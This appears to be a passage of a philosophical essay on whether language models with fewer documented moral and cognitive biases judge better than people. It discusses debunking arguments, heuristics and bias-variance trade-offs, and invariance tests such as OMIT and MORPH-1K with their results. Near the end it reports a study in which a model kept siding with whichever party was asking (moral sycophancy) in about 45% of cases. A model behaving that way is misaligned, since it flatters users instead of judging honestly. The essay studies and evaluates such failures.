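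This is a good objection to the hope that experiments will decide between moral theories. But the bias-freedom standard compares judges rather than theories. People often fail to apply principles they accept, as jurors may when race affects the sentences they give. Experiments can show that another judge applies the jurors' own principle better than they do, although no experiment can show whether race matters morally. The same is true of the respondent if she already believes that force is irrelevant.

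### Why narrow debunking can succeed

Kumar and May think debunking arguments go wrong when they target whole classes of moral belief. Such an argument has to identify an influence that is both defective and a main basis for those beliefs, and Kumar and May argue that the available candidates each meet only one of these conditions.

Framing effects are clearly a defect, but Kumar and May cite a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) in which about 80% of people's moral intuitions stayed the same when the framing changed. The figure would be higher if it included studies that found no effect. Disgust from an unrelated source is also a bad basis for moral judgment, but it seems to make people's verdicts only slightly harsher, if it affects them at all. Someone who would have rated an act 5 out of 100 for wrongness might rate it 15 and still not think it wrong. Disgust at the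 act itself may have more influence, but Kumar and May argue that it can respond to morally relevant information. This is a problem for Kelly's argument, which discounts disgust in general. Evolution, by contrast, helped to shape a great many moral beliefs, but its influence is not clearly a defect, because it worked partly by giving us concerns about fairness, reciprocity and harm, which are relevant to morality.

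Personal force illustrates the same trade-off. Kumar and May agree that it seems irrelevant on its own, but it substantially influences verdicts only when the agent also intends the harm and acts rather than merely failing to act. This combination resembles the legal notion of battery, and it is not obvious that morality should ignore it. So an argument based on force cannot discredit the general reluctance to kill one person to save five.

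They recommend a narrower argument about pairs of similar cases. If someone judges two cases differently mainly because of a difference that she has no good reason to treat as relevant, she is not justified in keeping both verdicts. Experiments suit this argument well because psychologists can change one feature of a case and see whether people's verdicts change, even without identifying everything that influences either verdict.

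The push and the trapdoor make a suitable pair because intention and action are the same in both. If force explains the respondent's different verdicts, she should change at least one of them, but the argument does not establish which. Königs points out that when verdicts vary with an irrelevant factor, both depend on it. Her condemnation of the push depends on force being present, and her approval of the trapdoor depends on it being absent. She could become consistent by condemning both acts or by approving of both.

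It is easy to forget this limit. Kumar and May discuss a study in which judges granted parole to about 65% of applicants just after a meal and to almost none just before one. Commentators often conclude that hungry judges are too harsh. But the figures would look the same if hungry judges were right and well-fed judges too lenient. (Kumar and May also warn against basing a debunking argument on a single study.)

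Demaree-Cotton, in *Debunking Arguments in Moral Psychology*, identifies the further mistake of assuming that a belief that depends on an irrelevant factor must come from a defective process. For example, someone who has just read a case about consent may notice a question of consent in the next case that she would otherwise have missed. Her verdict depends on the order of the cases, but her reasoning may be excellent. Yeo's debunker therefore has to rule out learning as the cause of an order effect. Even when learning is not the cause, dependence on order does not show that each of a judge's verdicts is badly founded.

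### When a model's departure counts as an improvement

If personal force is morally irrelevant, the respondent is wrong about either the push or the trapdoor. The model's verdicts avoid that inconsistency, though both may still be wrong. But if laying hands on a person is a distinct wrong, the model's verdicts miss a morally important difference. More data about how the model or the respondent reaches a verdict will not settle this, so the model's departure from people counts as an improvement only to someone who already accepts that personal force is irrelevant.

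Nearly everyone accepts this premise for question order. The order in which someone reads about two acts is not a feature of either act, although the order in which events happen can matter, as it does in a queue. Rini challenges our grounds for the premise, but even she thinks we are deeply inclined to accept it. People of almost any moral outlook can therefore fairly test a model by checking whether its verdicts change with question order, provided that learning does not explain the change.

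Nearness is a less settled case. Singer argued in 1972 that if we must save a child drowning in front of us, we must also help starving children far away. Kumar and May cite experimental work suggesting that people treat the two cases differently merely because of physical distance, and they say most of us agree that this is not a good reason. But Königs notes that a later study traced the apparent effect to other differences between the cases, including how directly people learn of the need, whether the victims belong to their group and how effective their help would be. Greene has replied that at least some of these differences are irrelevant too. Someone may accept that distance does not matter and still think it matters whether help will work or whether the child belongs to her own community. If a model gives near and distant victims equal weight, she will want to know which of these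 differences it ignores before calling it less biased.

The way a factor is described can also make the premise that it is morally irrelevant look more secure than it is. Singer claims that the age of a method of killing makes no moral difference. Kumar and May reply that the same description could separate refusing to share scarce food from killing someone with advanced torture techniques. People can agree that the age of a method is irrelevant without agreeing that the difference between these two acts is irrelevant. A test of whether models ignore an irrelevant factor has the same weakness if its designers describe the factor too crudely.

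The distinction between doing harm and allowing it is more disputed, and it divides consequentialists from many other philosophers. Kumar and May accept that it may be reasonable to judge active harm more severely. Consequentialists will see a model that ignores the distinction as less biased than people, but their opponents will think it has missed a reason not to kill.

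## The objection that removing biases can make judgment worse

Even if a human pattern of judgment is an error, removing it may not make a judge better. The error may be a side effect of a rule that usually works, or it may offset another error. A judge with no known human biases may also have other faults that make it worse than people.

### Shortcuts and their surroundings

Baron judges moral shortcuts by their consequences and finds that they often lead to bad results. Gigerenzer (2010), in *Moral Satisficing*, views them more favorably. He points out that people can work out the best action only in what he calls small worlds, where they know all the options, their consequences and how likely each consequence is. The footbridge case is a small world, because the story guarantees that the stranger's body will stop the trolley. Most real decisions belong to large worlds, where people lack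 this knowledge and can be surprised. Gigerenzer argues that people cope by satisficing, which means relying on heuristics that ignore some information and do not aim at the best result. He thinks we should judge a heuristic by how well it works in the setting where it is used, and that consistency matters only where it serves some purpose.

One of his examples is the rule "If there is a default, do nothing about it." In the figures he uses, about 12% of Germans were potential organ donors, compared with 99.9% of Austrians. Germans had to sign up, whereas Austrians were donors unless they opted out. In an online experiment, Americans imagined that they had just moved to a new state. More than 80% ended up as donors when donation was the default, about twice as many as when they had to opt in. With no default, a large majority chose to be donors.

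If donating is the better choice, a judge that ignored defaults would correct many Germans but would tell most Austrians to do what they were already doing. The same shortcut has good results under one law and bad results under the other, so Gigerenzer recommends changing the law rather than trying to change people's minds. (The example is about what people do more than what they think is right. Most Germans say they approve of donation, whether or not they have signed up.)

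### Why a biased rule can be more accurate

Gigerenzer claims that a shortcut can be more accurate than a full calculation, which is stronger than the usual defense that shortcuts save effort but lose some accuracy. The economist Harry Markowitz received a Nobel Prize for a method of computing the best mix of investments from past returns, yet when he invested for his own retirement, he split his money equally among the options. In later studies, the equal split outperformed the optimizing method, even though the calculations used ten years of stock data. With 50 investments to choose from, the optimizing method would have needed about 500 years of data to do better.

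The explanation depends on a technical sense of "bias". In statistics, the bias of a method is the gap between the true value and the average of the estimates the method would give across many possible sets of data. Its variance measures how widely those estimates scatter around their own average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* derives the standard result for the expected squared error of an estimate of a fixed quantity:

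$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Suppose an aid program saves 12 lives in an average year, with a standard deviation of 5. One official assumes that every program saves 10 lives a year. His estimate has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its squared error is always 4. Another official averages the program's own results. Her estimate has no bias, but its variance after $n$ years is $25/n$. Its expected squared error is 25 after one year and about 4.2 after six, so the biased estimate is more accurate on average until she has seven years of results.

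Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, report the same pattern in 20 real data sets. One task was to predict which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate, using cues such as writing scores. Multiple regression, which estimates a weight for each cue, fitted the known cases better than tallying, which gives every cue equal weight. But tallying was more accurate on new cases. An even simpler rule, which uses only the most reliable cue that distinguishes the two options, did better still. Earlier research suggested that tallying does well when the outcome is hard to predict, there are no more than ten cases for each cue, and the cues are correlated.

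The objection is a good reason to keep some moral biases, but not others. It can justify a fixed rule such as refusing to harm one person to benefit several, because someone who is bad at predicting consequences may do better by following the rule than by calculating each time, even if the rule is sometimes wrong. But it does not justify order effects. Suppose a woman rates an act 60 out of 100 for wrongness when she reads about it first and 40 when she reads about it second. The order adds variance to her answers. If she stopped responding to order and her average answer stayed the same, her expected error would fall.

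### Whether a debiased model is neutral

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) apply this line of thought to language models in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, a comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They contrast cognitive biases, such as framing effects, with social stereotypes. Researchers broadly agree that models should repeat fewer stereotypes. Dentella and colleagues say that researchers have started to remove cognitive biases too, without a similar discussion of whether they should. They think this effort rests on two assumptions, and they dispute both.

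One assumption behind this standard is that cognitive biases do nothing useful. Most people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two figures are equivalent. Dentella and colleagues point out that a physician may choose the positive or negative description in light of the available alternatives, which guides patients as they decide. This is a reasonable defense of patients who take a hint from their doctor's wording, but in that setting the wording carries extra information, so the two descriptions are not really equivalent. The defense does not apply when an experimenter assigns the wording at random, because the wording then carries no such information.

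The other assumption is that a model without cognitive biases would be neutral. Dentella and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that will hit three pedestrians if it stays on course and one if it turns. A car with a bias toward inaction hits the three, which is not a neutral outcome. But a designer who corrects the bias also has to make a moral choice about what the car should do instead.

They are right about this, but the bias-freedom standard does not require neutrality. Its supporters claim that a model with fewer biases judges better, and removing a bias can itself involve taking a moral position. A judge who ignores race when sentencing, for example, has taken a position on whether race should count. The objection is more damaging to anyone who advertises a debiased model as impartial. Dentella and colleagues worry about such claims because people already tend to trust automated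 systems too much.

Dentella and colleagues see two ways to proceed. Researchers could try to remove all cognitive biases, with wholly logical thinking as the ideal. Or they could keep the biases that work well in practice, but then someone has to decide what counts as working well, and the answer may differ between cultures, age groups and situations. Dentella and colleagues recommend neither option and ask researchers to be clear about their goals.

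### Errors that cancel

A bias that does no good by itself may still be offsetting another one. Suppose the right amount for a donor to give after a flood abroad is £100. She cares less about foreigners than she should, which subtracts £30, but a photograph of a crying child adds £25, so she gives £95. If she learns to ignore photographs but keeps her attitude to foreigners, she gives £70, and her error grows from £5 to £30. If she corrects only her attitude to foreigners, she gives £125, and her error grows to £25. When two errors pull in opposite directions, removing one makes the result more accurate only if the removed error is more than twice as large as the other.

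Gigerenzer makes a related argument against the view that people who cannot calculate the best action should come as close to the full calculation as they can. He uses the theory of the second best, a theorem from economics. It states that if one condition for an optimal outcome cannot be met, meeting more of the others may raise welfare, lower it or leave it unchanged. We therefore cannot assume that a partial correction will help, though the theorem does not show that it will do harm.

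This is a serious problem for the bias-freedom standard, which would count the donor's new indifference to photographs as an improvement. The problem would remain even if a model lost every documented bias. Which biases are documented depends on what psychologists have chosen to study, and a documented bias may be offsetting an error that nobody has documented.

But errors that cancel in one case often don't cancel in another. Suppose £100 is also the right amount when the flood is in the donor's own country. She gives local victims £125 if she sees a photograph of them and £100 if she doesn't, and she gives foreign victims £70 if she sees no photograph. If all four situations are equally common, her average error is £15. If she ignored photographs, she would give £70 to foreign victims and £100 to local ones, and her average error would still be £15. So her response to photographs does no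 good on average, although it looked useful in the first case.

### Overlooking what matters

A judge can also go wrong before any of these biases operates, by failing to notice what matters in a situation. Kilov and colleagues tested this ability in two experiments. The first used 12 short cases from published research. In one, a technology reviewer has to choose between criticizing a potentially harmful product and staying silent to protect her relationship with its maker. Such a case leaves little to notice, because its author has already picked out the facts that matter.

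Six language models and a group of lay people did the same five tasks for each case. They listed up to five morally relevant features, divided 100 points of importance among them, explained why each one mattered, recommended an action, and named further information that would help. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any task, and four of the six did significantly better at identifying relevant features.

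For the second experiment, the researchers selected 30 stories from an unpublished collection of 351 and had GPT-4o rewrite them without morally loaded language. An expert in moral philosophy then chose the best 12, which Kilov and colleagues reproduce in the extended version of the paper. The stories are full of irrelevant detail. In one, Ethan volunteers for a cat rescue and visits a home to see whether a cat could live there. It is a warm day after rain, dogs are barking, and a train passes. The family's three young children are thin, wear threadbare clothes and try to hug him. Ethan reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat and tells his boss what he saw. She tells him not to mention it to anyone else. The question is what, if anything, he should do next.

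The same six models answered, along with a new group of lay people and 12 professional philosophers, though the researchers used answers from only nine of the philosophers. This time 586 people made the comparisons, and the design called for 2,688 of them. The researchers report each model's performance as a number $\beta$, the logarithm of its odds of beating the lay people's answer. The chance that an assessor prefers the model's answer is therefore $1/(1+e^{-\beta})$, which gives these figures for identifying the relevant features:

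| Model | Published cases | New stories with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

Claude and Gemini also did significantly worse than lay people at weighing the features in the new stories. No model differed significantly from lay people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, and Gemini did better at spotting missing information.

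Kilov and colleagues call the result a "striking reversal", but the differences are modest. Even Claude's list would win about 41 comparisons in 100. The comparison also favored people, because the researchers picked the best human answer to each case but used each model's first answer. They did this in both experiments, so it does not explain why the models did worse in the second. More worryingly, the philosophers did no better than lay people on any of the tasks. They may be no better at this, or untrained assessors may not recognize a better answer. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are poor evidence about current models.

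The experiment matters here mainly because it shows a kind of failure that tests for bias can miss. If a judge overlooks the children in Ethan's story, it will probably overlook them again when Ethan's name or the weather is changed, and give the same verdict. It then passes the invariance test because it missed the most important fact in both versions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related point, drawing on work by Haas and colleagues: moral competence depends on many interacting considerations, some of them irrelevant. A test that varies one irrelevant feature at a time examines only a small part of that competence.

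Haas and colleagues also describe the facsimile problem, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains as the possibility that a model imitates the form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments behind it. A model that has read about the disease programs might answer both versions consistently and still be swayed by the framing of a less famous case. Models can also have biases that people lack, such as the yes-no bias, a tendency to favor one of the two answers even when the question is reversed.

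### The case-by-case reply

Supporters of the weak version of the standard can accept much of this, since they treat freedom from a documented bias as only one mark of better judgment. A judge that overlooks the children is a counterexample only to the strong version, on which freedom from the documented biases is enough. The donor is a harder case, because her judgment gets worse when she loses one bias and nothing else about her changes. A supporter can reply that this is unusual. Let $b$ be the error a judge loses and $a$ the error that remains. Over many cases, losing $b$ reduces the average squared error if

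$$\text{average of } (b^2 + 2ab) > 0$$

Since $b^2$ is never negative, this holds for any real error $b$ unless the two errors tend to be in opposite directions. So it is reasonable to expect an improvement until someone gives evidence that a particular bias offsets another.

The same reply applies to shortcuts. In *Moral intuition = fast and frugal heuristics?*, Gigerenzer (2008) himself says that heuristics explain what people do and "are not normative ideals". His later examples include shortcuts that fail. Copying one's peers can lead people to give to charity or to discriminate against minorities. Parents who divide their time equally among their children each day will give two children equal time over the whole of childhood, but not three. Suppose three children are born three years apart and each leaves home at 18. If the parents have one unit of time to give each year, the oldest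 and youngest receive 8.5 units each and the middle child receives 7, because the middle child is never the only child at home.

We can tell that the shortcut fails in that example because we know what the parents wanted to achieve. We can similarly judge the equal split by its investment returns. Gigerenzer says that his theory can help people reach a moral goal but does not tell them which goals to have. So someone who defends a disputed moral bias as a useful shortcut has to say what it is useful for, which requires a moral premise, just as a debunking argument does.

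A shortcut that helps people may also be unnecessary for a model. The equal split is better only when data are scarce, and a model may have far more relevant data than any person. But on a new kind of problem, both may have too little experience to predict the consequences of an act, and a fixed rule against causing harm could then be more reliable than trying to calculate them.

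## Testing whether a verdict survives morally irrelevant changes

An invariance test can find moral errors without settling which answers are right, so it needs no human reference standard. In Yeo's example, the tester can tell that the cat is bad at recognizing spiders without knowing which box holds one. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* likewise proposes measuring moral competence by structural conditions, before anyone decides which values a model should have.

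Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, developed the method for machines that outperform people, since nobody can grade those machines' individual decisions. One machine they tested was Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess better than any human. Rotating or mirroring the board does not change who is winning if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. But when they rotated or mirrored 200,000 such positions, the program's evaluation, which runs from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, varied by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of them. In each of those cases, at least one evaluation was badly wrong. The program would still beat the people who found the mistakes, so a failed test does not show that a machine judges worse than people do.

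### What a flip proves

As in the jury example, a judge who gives different verdicts on two cases with the same correct verdict is wrong about at least one of them. A judge who does this on 40 pairs out of 100 has therefore given at least 40 wrong answers out of 200, an error rate of at least 20%.

There is also an upper limit if the questions are yes/no, because one of two conflicting answers must then be right. The same judge could be wrong about both cases in the other 60 pairs, which would bring her total to 160 wrong answers. If $f$ is the flip rate, then

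$$\frac{f}{2} \le \text{error rate} \le 1 - \frac{f}{2}$$

For a judge who never flips, the error rate can be anything from 0 to 100%.

The lower limit holds only if each case has a single acceptable verdict. Fluri and colleagues assume that a correct answer exists even when nobody knows it, which is a safe assumption in chess. In ethics, both options may sometimes be acceptable, and a judge who recommends one today and the other tomorrow has then made no error about either case, though she may still have treated two people unequally. If both options are acceptable in a share $p$ of the pairs, the lower limit on the error rate falls to $(f-p)/2$. With 40 flips and 25 such pairs, the guaranteed number of wrong answers falls from 40 to 15. Designers of moral tests often prefer hard dilemmas, where $p$ is probably largest.

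### Flips that happen by chance

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may give different answers to the same question. Suppose a model calls an act wrong 90% of the time, whichever version of the case it gets. Its two answers will differ in 18% of pairs ($2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1$), even though the change between versions has no effect on the model. Each differing pair still contains an error, but it is not evidence that an irrelevant feature influenced the model.

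To distinguish the effect of changing a post from the models' ordinary inconsistency, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, first measured how often models gave different verdicts on the same post. They took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged each original post three times. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict. On average, a model's three verdicts were not all the same for 8.3% of posts, ranging from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 13.4% for DeepSeek V3. A fifth model then rewrote the posts in eleven ways, and each of the four judged each new version once.

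Small edits, such as adding a remark about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that this is largely within the models' own randomness, since three verdicts on the same unedited post disagreed for 8.3% of posts. But this comparison probably understates the effect of the edits. A post counts toward the 8.3% if any one of its three verdicts differs from the others, whereas an edit counts as changing the verdict only if a single new verdict differs from the most common of the three. When one verdict in three is the odd one out, a single verdict has only a one-in-three chance of being it, so randomness alone should change fewer than 8.3% of verdicts. For GPT-4.1, even the published figures show an effect, since small edits changed 7.3% of its verdicts, more than the share of posts on which its repeated verdicts disagreed.

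Retelling the story from another point of view had a much larger effect, changing 24.3% of verdicts. These flips are failures only if the retelling altered nothing morally relevant. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all kept the core conflict. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that rewriting can subtly change how responsible someone seems, how clear their intentions are or how close the people are to each other. A careful reader could also reasonably discount a first-person account because it may be self-serving, then accept the same facts from a neutral narrator. The first-person version also replaced the forum's crude term for someone who behaves badly with "at fault", which slightly changes the question.

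Even a small edit can remove morally relevant details. One of the edits that changed most models' verdicts deleted a sentence giving the narrator's height, age and weight from a post about body image.

The researchers separate out edits that added a persuasive sentence, because these could be morally relevant. For example, the narrator might admit that it was not the first time she had reacted this way. These edits changed 10.8% of verdicts. A past pattern of behavior is a reason to think differently about someone, so a judge who ignored it would not necessarily be better.

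The most convincing failures came from changes that did not alter the story. Asking models to explain before giving a verdict, rather than after, changed 22.8% of verdicts on the original posts. Moving the instructions into the system message, where developers usually put a model's standing instructions, changed 22.5%. The position of the instructions has no bearing on who was in the wrong, so if each post has one correct verdict, at least 11% of the answers in that comparison were wrong. Among models that reason at length before answering, 19.4% of verdicts changed across a larger sample.

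Removing the set format changed 55% of verdicts, but this figure is less reliable because the models replied with free-form advice, which another model had to sort into the five categories. When two people sorted a sample of the replies, they agreed on only 66% of them.

### Two opposite inconsistencies

A test that looks for inconsistency in only one direction can miss it in the other. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, show how this can happen with omission bias. Their test, OMIT, has 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, leaving it badly injured and suffering in the road. In the first version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is waiting for the driver's word, and the question is whether the driver should give it. In the second, the friend will kill the deer unless the driver intervenes, and the question is whether the driver should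 stop the friend.

A model that favors killing the deer should answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, while one that favors leaving it alive should answer "no" and then "yes". Both patterns are consistent about the outcome. Answering "no" both times leaves the deer alive in one version and lets it die in the other, which Lee and colleagues count as omission bias. They count "yes" both times as action bias. The omission, action and consistent rates are the shares of pairs in each group, and the first two add up to the flip rate for outcomes.

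| Model | Omission rate | Action rate | Consistent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest omission rate of the eight models, so a test for omission bias alone would rank it first. But it also had the highest action rate, because it tended to intervene regardless of the outcome. It was inconsistent about the outcome in 29.0% of pairs, nearly twice as often as Llama 3.1 70B (15.6%).

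These rates are a poor guide to how often models behave this way in general. Lee and colleagues started with 657 pairs based on ambiguous dilemmas from an existing collection. They had a model answer each pair from five philosophical viewpoints, including utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, and kept the pairs on which at least two viewpoints consistently favored opposite outcomes. The eight models' average omission rate was about 30% on the pairs they kept and 12% on a sample of those they dropped. More than one verdict is most likely to be acceptable where moral theories conflict, so few of the flips here can be shown to be errors. Philosophers also dispute whether answering "no" to both versions is an error. Because "no" always means inaction, a model that tends to answer "no" to any question would get the same score as one that prefers inaction.

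Lee and colleagues then tried four instructions meant to reduce the bias. The figures are averages over the eight models:

| Instruction | Omission rate | Action rate | Consistent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately (no intervention) | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step, then answer | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Answer, argue for the opposite, answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
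| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

The two instructions that made the results worse both require a tentative answer first. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model under uncertainty may begin by preferring inaction and then produce reasons for it. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

Telling models to think step by step cut the omission rate by more than half, but the action rate rose about as much as the consistent rate did. Lee and colleagues followed 517 pairs in which a model had originally answered "no" twice. With the instruction, 270 became consistent, 174 stayed the same and 73 changed to "yes" twice. Those 270 pairs alone would have raised the consistent rate by about 15 percentage points, but it rose by only 8, so the instruction must also have made more than a hundred previously consistent pairs inconsistent.

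### Stable reasons

A verdict can stay the same while the reasons for it change. A model might condemn a theft because the victim was poor and then, after reading an irrelevant story, condemn it only because theft is illegal. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether models name the same morally relevant features when a case contains distractions. The test, MORPH-1K, has 1,000 short cases written by a language model. They cover concerns such as harm, fairness and loyalty in settings from personal relationships to the treatment of outsiders.

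Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, listed the relevant features of each case. They did so again after the researchers put a short emotional story before the case, added irrelevant details to it, or placed it after an unrelated conversation. A separate program converted each feature into numbers representing its meaning. The researchers matched every feature in one list with the most similar feature in the other and averaged the similarities. A score of 1 means the program detected no difference in meaning.

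The models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86. Lists for unrelated cases had an average similarity of 0.61, and every model scored well above its own baseline for unrelated cases. A very small model with half a billion parameters sometimes scored no better than the baseline, which suggests that the measure can detect failure. Most kinds of distraction changed how many features the models listed, but Kilov and colleagues think this mainly reflects how finely the models divided up the same content.

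They admit that the extra or missing features could instead be moral changes that their measure is too coarse to detect. Suppose, for example, that a model lists eight features of a case, one of which is that a child is going hungry. With distractions added, it lists the other seven in the same words and omits the child. If the closest match for the missing feature has a similarity of 0.6, the average similarity is $(7 \times 1 + 0.6)/8 = 0.95$. That is higher than the average for any of the eight models tested, although the model has omitted what may be the most important fact.

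Kilov and colleagues present their result as more optimistic than that of their 2025 experiment, in which several models were worse than lay people at picking out relevant features among irrelevant details. The models are newer, but the task is also easier in one respect, because the researchers preferred cases with a lot of clearly moral vocabulary for MORPH-1K, whereas the earlier stories had such language removed. A model may keep finding a moral problem that the text states plainly and still miss one that it has to infer from a detail such as threadbare clothes.

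The result also seems to conflict with *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), the source of the emotional stories in MORPH-1K. Its abstract reports that distractors, including pictures and stories, could shift models' moral judgments by over 30% even in unambiguous scenarios. Both findings could be true, because the result above concerns the features that models list rather than their judgments. A model could list the same features with a distractor present but weigh them differently.

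### Consistency within one moral theory

A model that contradicts itself might be drawing on different moral theories at different times. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tried to rule this out by keeping the theory fixed. They wrote four scenarios and nine questions per scenario, three each in the style of deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics (which judges acts by the character they express). Three fairly small models answered all 36 questions. The researchers translated the answers into formal logic and looked for contradictions between answers to questions about the same scenario in the same style.

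Their headline figure is a contradiction rate of up to 78%. It comes from one combination, the deontological questions about whether to lie to a mother with dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband, where 7 of the 9 pairs of answers contradicted each other. Across all the combinations in their tables, 19 of 108 pairs did, or about 18%.

Even that number is probably too high, because the questions differ in more than wording. One asks whether lying to the mother, described as violating a universal duty, is morally correct. Another asks whether telling her the truth, described as rigid adherence to a rule, is morally correct. These questions are about opposite acts, and each contains a different argument. In the example Nokhiz and colleagues work through, one answer is that the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and the other is that it depends on weighing honesty against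 harm and considering the long-term effects. They count these as conflicting, but a person could easily believe both. The questions also never name the theory, so a model that mixed duties with consequences did not break any commitment it had been told to adopt.

The idea behind the test is still useful, because even people who reject a moral theory can check whether a model that claims to apply it does so consistently. A better test would state the theory and change only details that are irrelevant under it.

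### The judge who always condemns

A judge who condemns every act, from murder to giving a friend a lift to the station, has a flip rate of zero, because no change of wording, order or point of view alters his verdict. If half the acts are permissible, he is still wrong half the time.

In MORPH-1K, Kilov and colleagues call invariance "necessary but not sufficient" for moral sensitivity and point out that a model giving the same generic answer to everything would score as perfectly invariant. They recommend also checking the quality of some answers.

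Fluri and colleagues give another reason why passing is weaker evidence than failing. One contradiction proves that a judge is inconsistent, but a judge that passes every test it is practical to run might still contradict itself on the next pair. The number of failures found also depends on how hard testers look. When Fluri and colleagues deliberately searched for chess positions that would make the program fail, they found up to nine times as many failures as when they chose positions at random.

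Developers can also train a model to be more stable without making it wiser. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that learned from rewards it assigned to its own moral arguments. Reversing the order of the two options changed its verdict in 14.3% of difficult dilemmas before this training and 6.6% afterwards. Its rate of moral sycophancy, the tendency to side with whichever party to a conflict is asking, stayed at about 45%. Simply putting a few arbitrary examples in the prompt reduced the order flips further, to 4.3%, and did not reduce the sycophancy either. A low flip rate for one irrelevant feature is therefore poor evidence that a model ignores others.

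The bias-freedom standard compares models with people, so applying it also requires knowing how often people flip on the same pairs. OMIT, MORPH-1K and the studies of forum posts and moral theories do not measure this. Even if they did, a lower flip rate would not show that a model judges better. Suppose people flip on 40% of a set of yes/no pairs and a model flips on 10%. People's error rate could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, and the model's anywhere from 5% to 95%. The model avoids some errors that people certainly make, but it may make more of the errors that these tests cannot detect.

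### Pairs that ought to get different verdicts

A test can catch a judge who always condemns by including changes that should alter the verdict. UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, explains this using the roadmap for testing moral competence that Haas and colleagues published in *Nature*. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine when the lie protects a surprise party. Whether one lies on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on the roadmap, says that a competent model must respond to the relevant reasons, so a test should vary both relevant and irrelevant details.

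If two cases have different correct verdicts and a judge gives the same verdict on both, at least one of his answers is wrong. Given 100 pairs, each with a lie that protects a surprise party and a lie that conceals an affair, the judge who always condemns fails every pair and gets 100 of his 200 answers wrong. The same test would detect a model that is merely insensitive to the moral difference between the two cases.

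The test also has to specify which way the verdict should change. Otherwise, a judge who condemned every surprise party and approved of every concealed affair would pass, despite being wrong every time. Fluri and colleagues specified a direction when they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to decide whether to release suspects on bail. A longer criminal record should not improve a suspect's chances, but the model sometimes granted bail only after the researchers added a crime to the record.

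These tests require stronger moral premises than an ordinary invariance test. To use the surprise party example, we have to agree that the two lies differ morally and on which is worse. People agree most easily about familiar examples, but May warns that models have probably been trained on the standard questions and the commentary on them, so testers need new questions.

When people dispute whether a feature is morally relevant, they will also disagree about whether two cases that differ in it should get the same verdict. The push and trapdoor cases, for example, belong in an invariance test only if personal force is morally irrelevant. If it is relevant, the verdicts may need to differ.

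## Asking whether people disown their own response on reflection

When people dispute whether a feature matters morally, researchers can ask those whose verdicts depended on it whether it should have counted. For example, a respondent might condemn pushing a stranger off a footbridge but approve of dropping him through a trapdoor. Researchers could show her both answers, explain that muscular force accounts for the difference, and ask whether she thinks it should have. If she says no, she has to give up at least one of her verdicts.

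On this proposal, a response is a bias if the person who gave it rejects it after learning what produced it. The respondent supplies the moral premise that a debunking argument needs. A consequentialist and a deontologist can therefore agree that she made a mistake by her own standards, even if they disagree about which verdict she should keep.

### From Rawls to Allais

The idea owes much to Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he started from "considered judgments", which people make when their sense of justice is likely to work well. He set aside judgments made hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when the person stands to gain from the answer. The remaining judgments are used in the search for reflective equilibrium, in which a person may revise either a principle or a judgment when the two conflict.

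On reflection, the trapdoor respondent may decide that force is irrelevant and change a verdict, or she may decide that laying hands on someone is a distinct wrong and keep both verdicts. An experiment that only let people change their verdicts would have ruled out the second outcome in advance.

Decision theorists have run experiments of this kind since the 1960s, on choices between gambles. Many start from a problem that the economist Maurice Allais devised. People choose between two options, and a draw from 100 numbered tickets determines the payout. The safe option pays $1 million whichever ticket comes up. The risky option pays nothing on ticket 1, $5 million on tickets 2 to 11, and $1 million on the rest. Many people take the safe option. In a second problem, tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing under either option, and everything else stays the same. Many of the same people then take the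 risky option.

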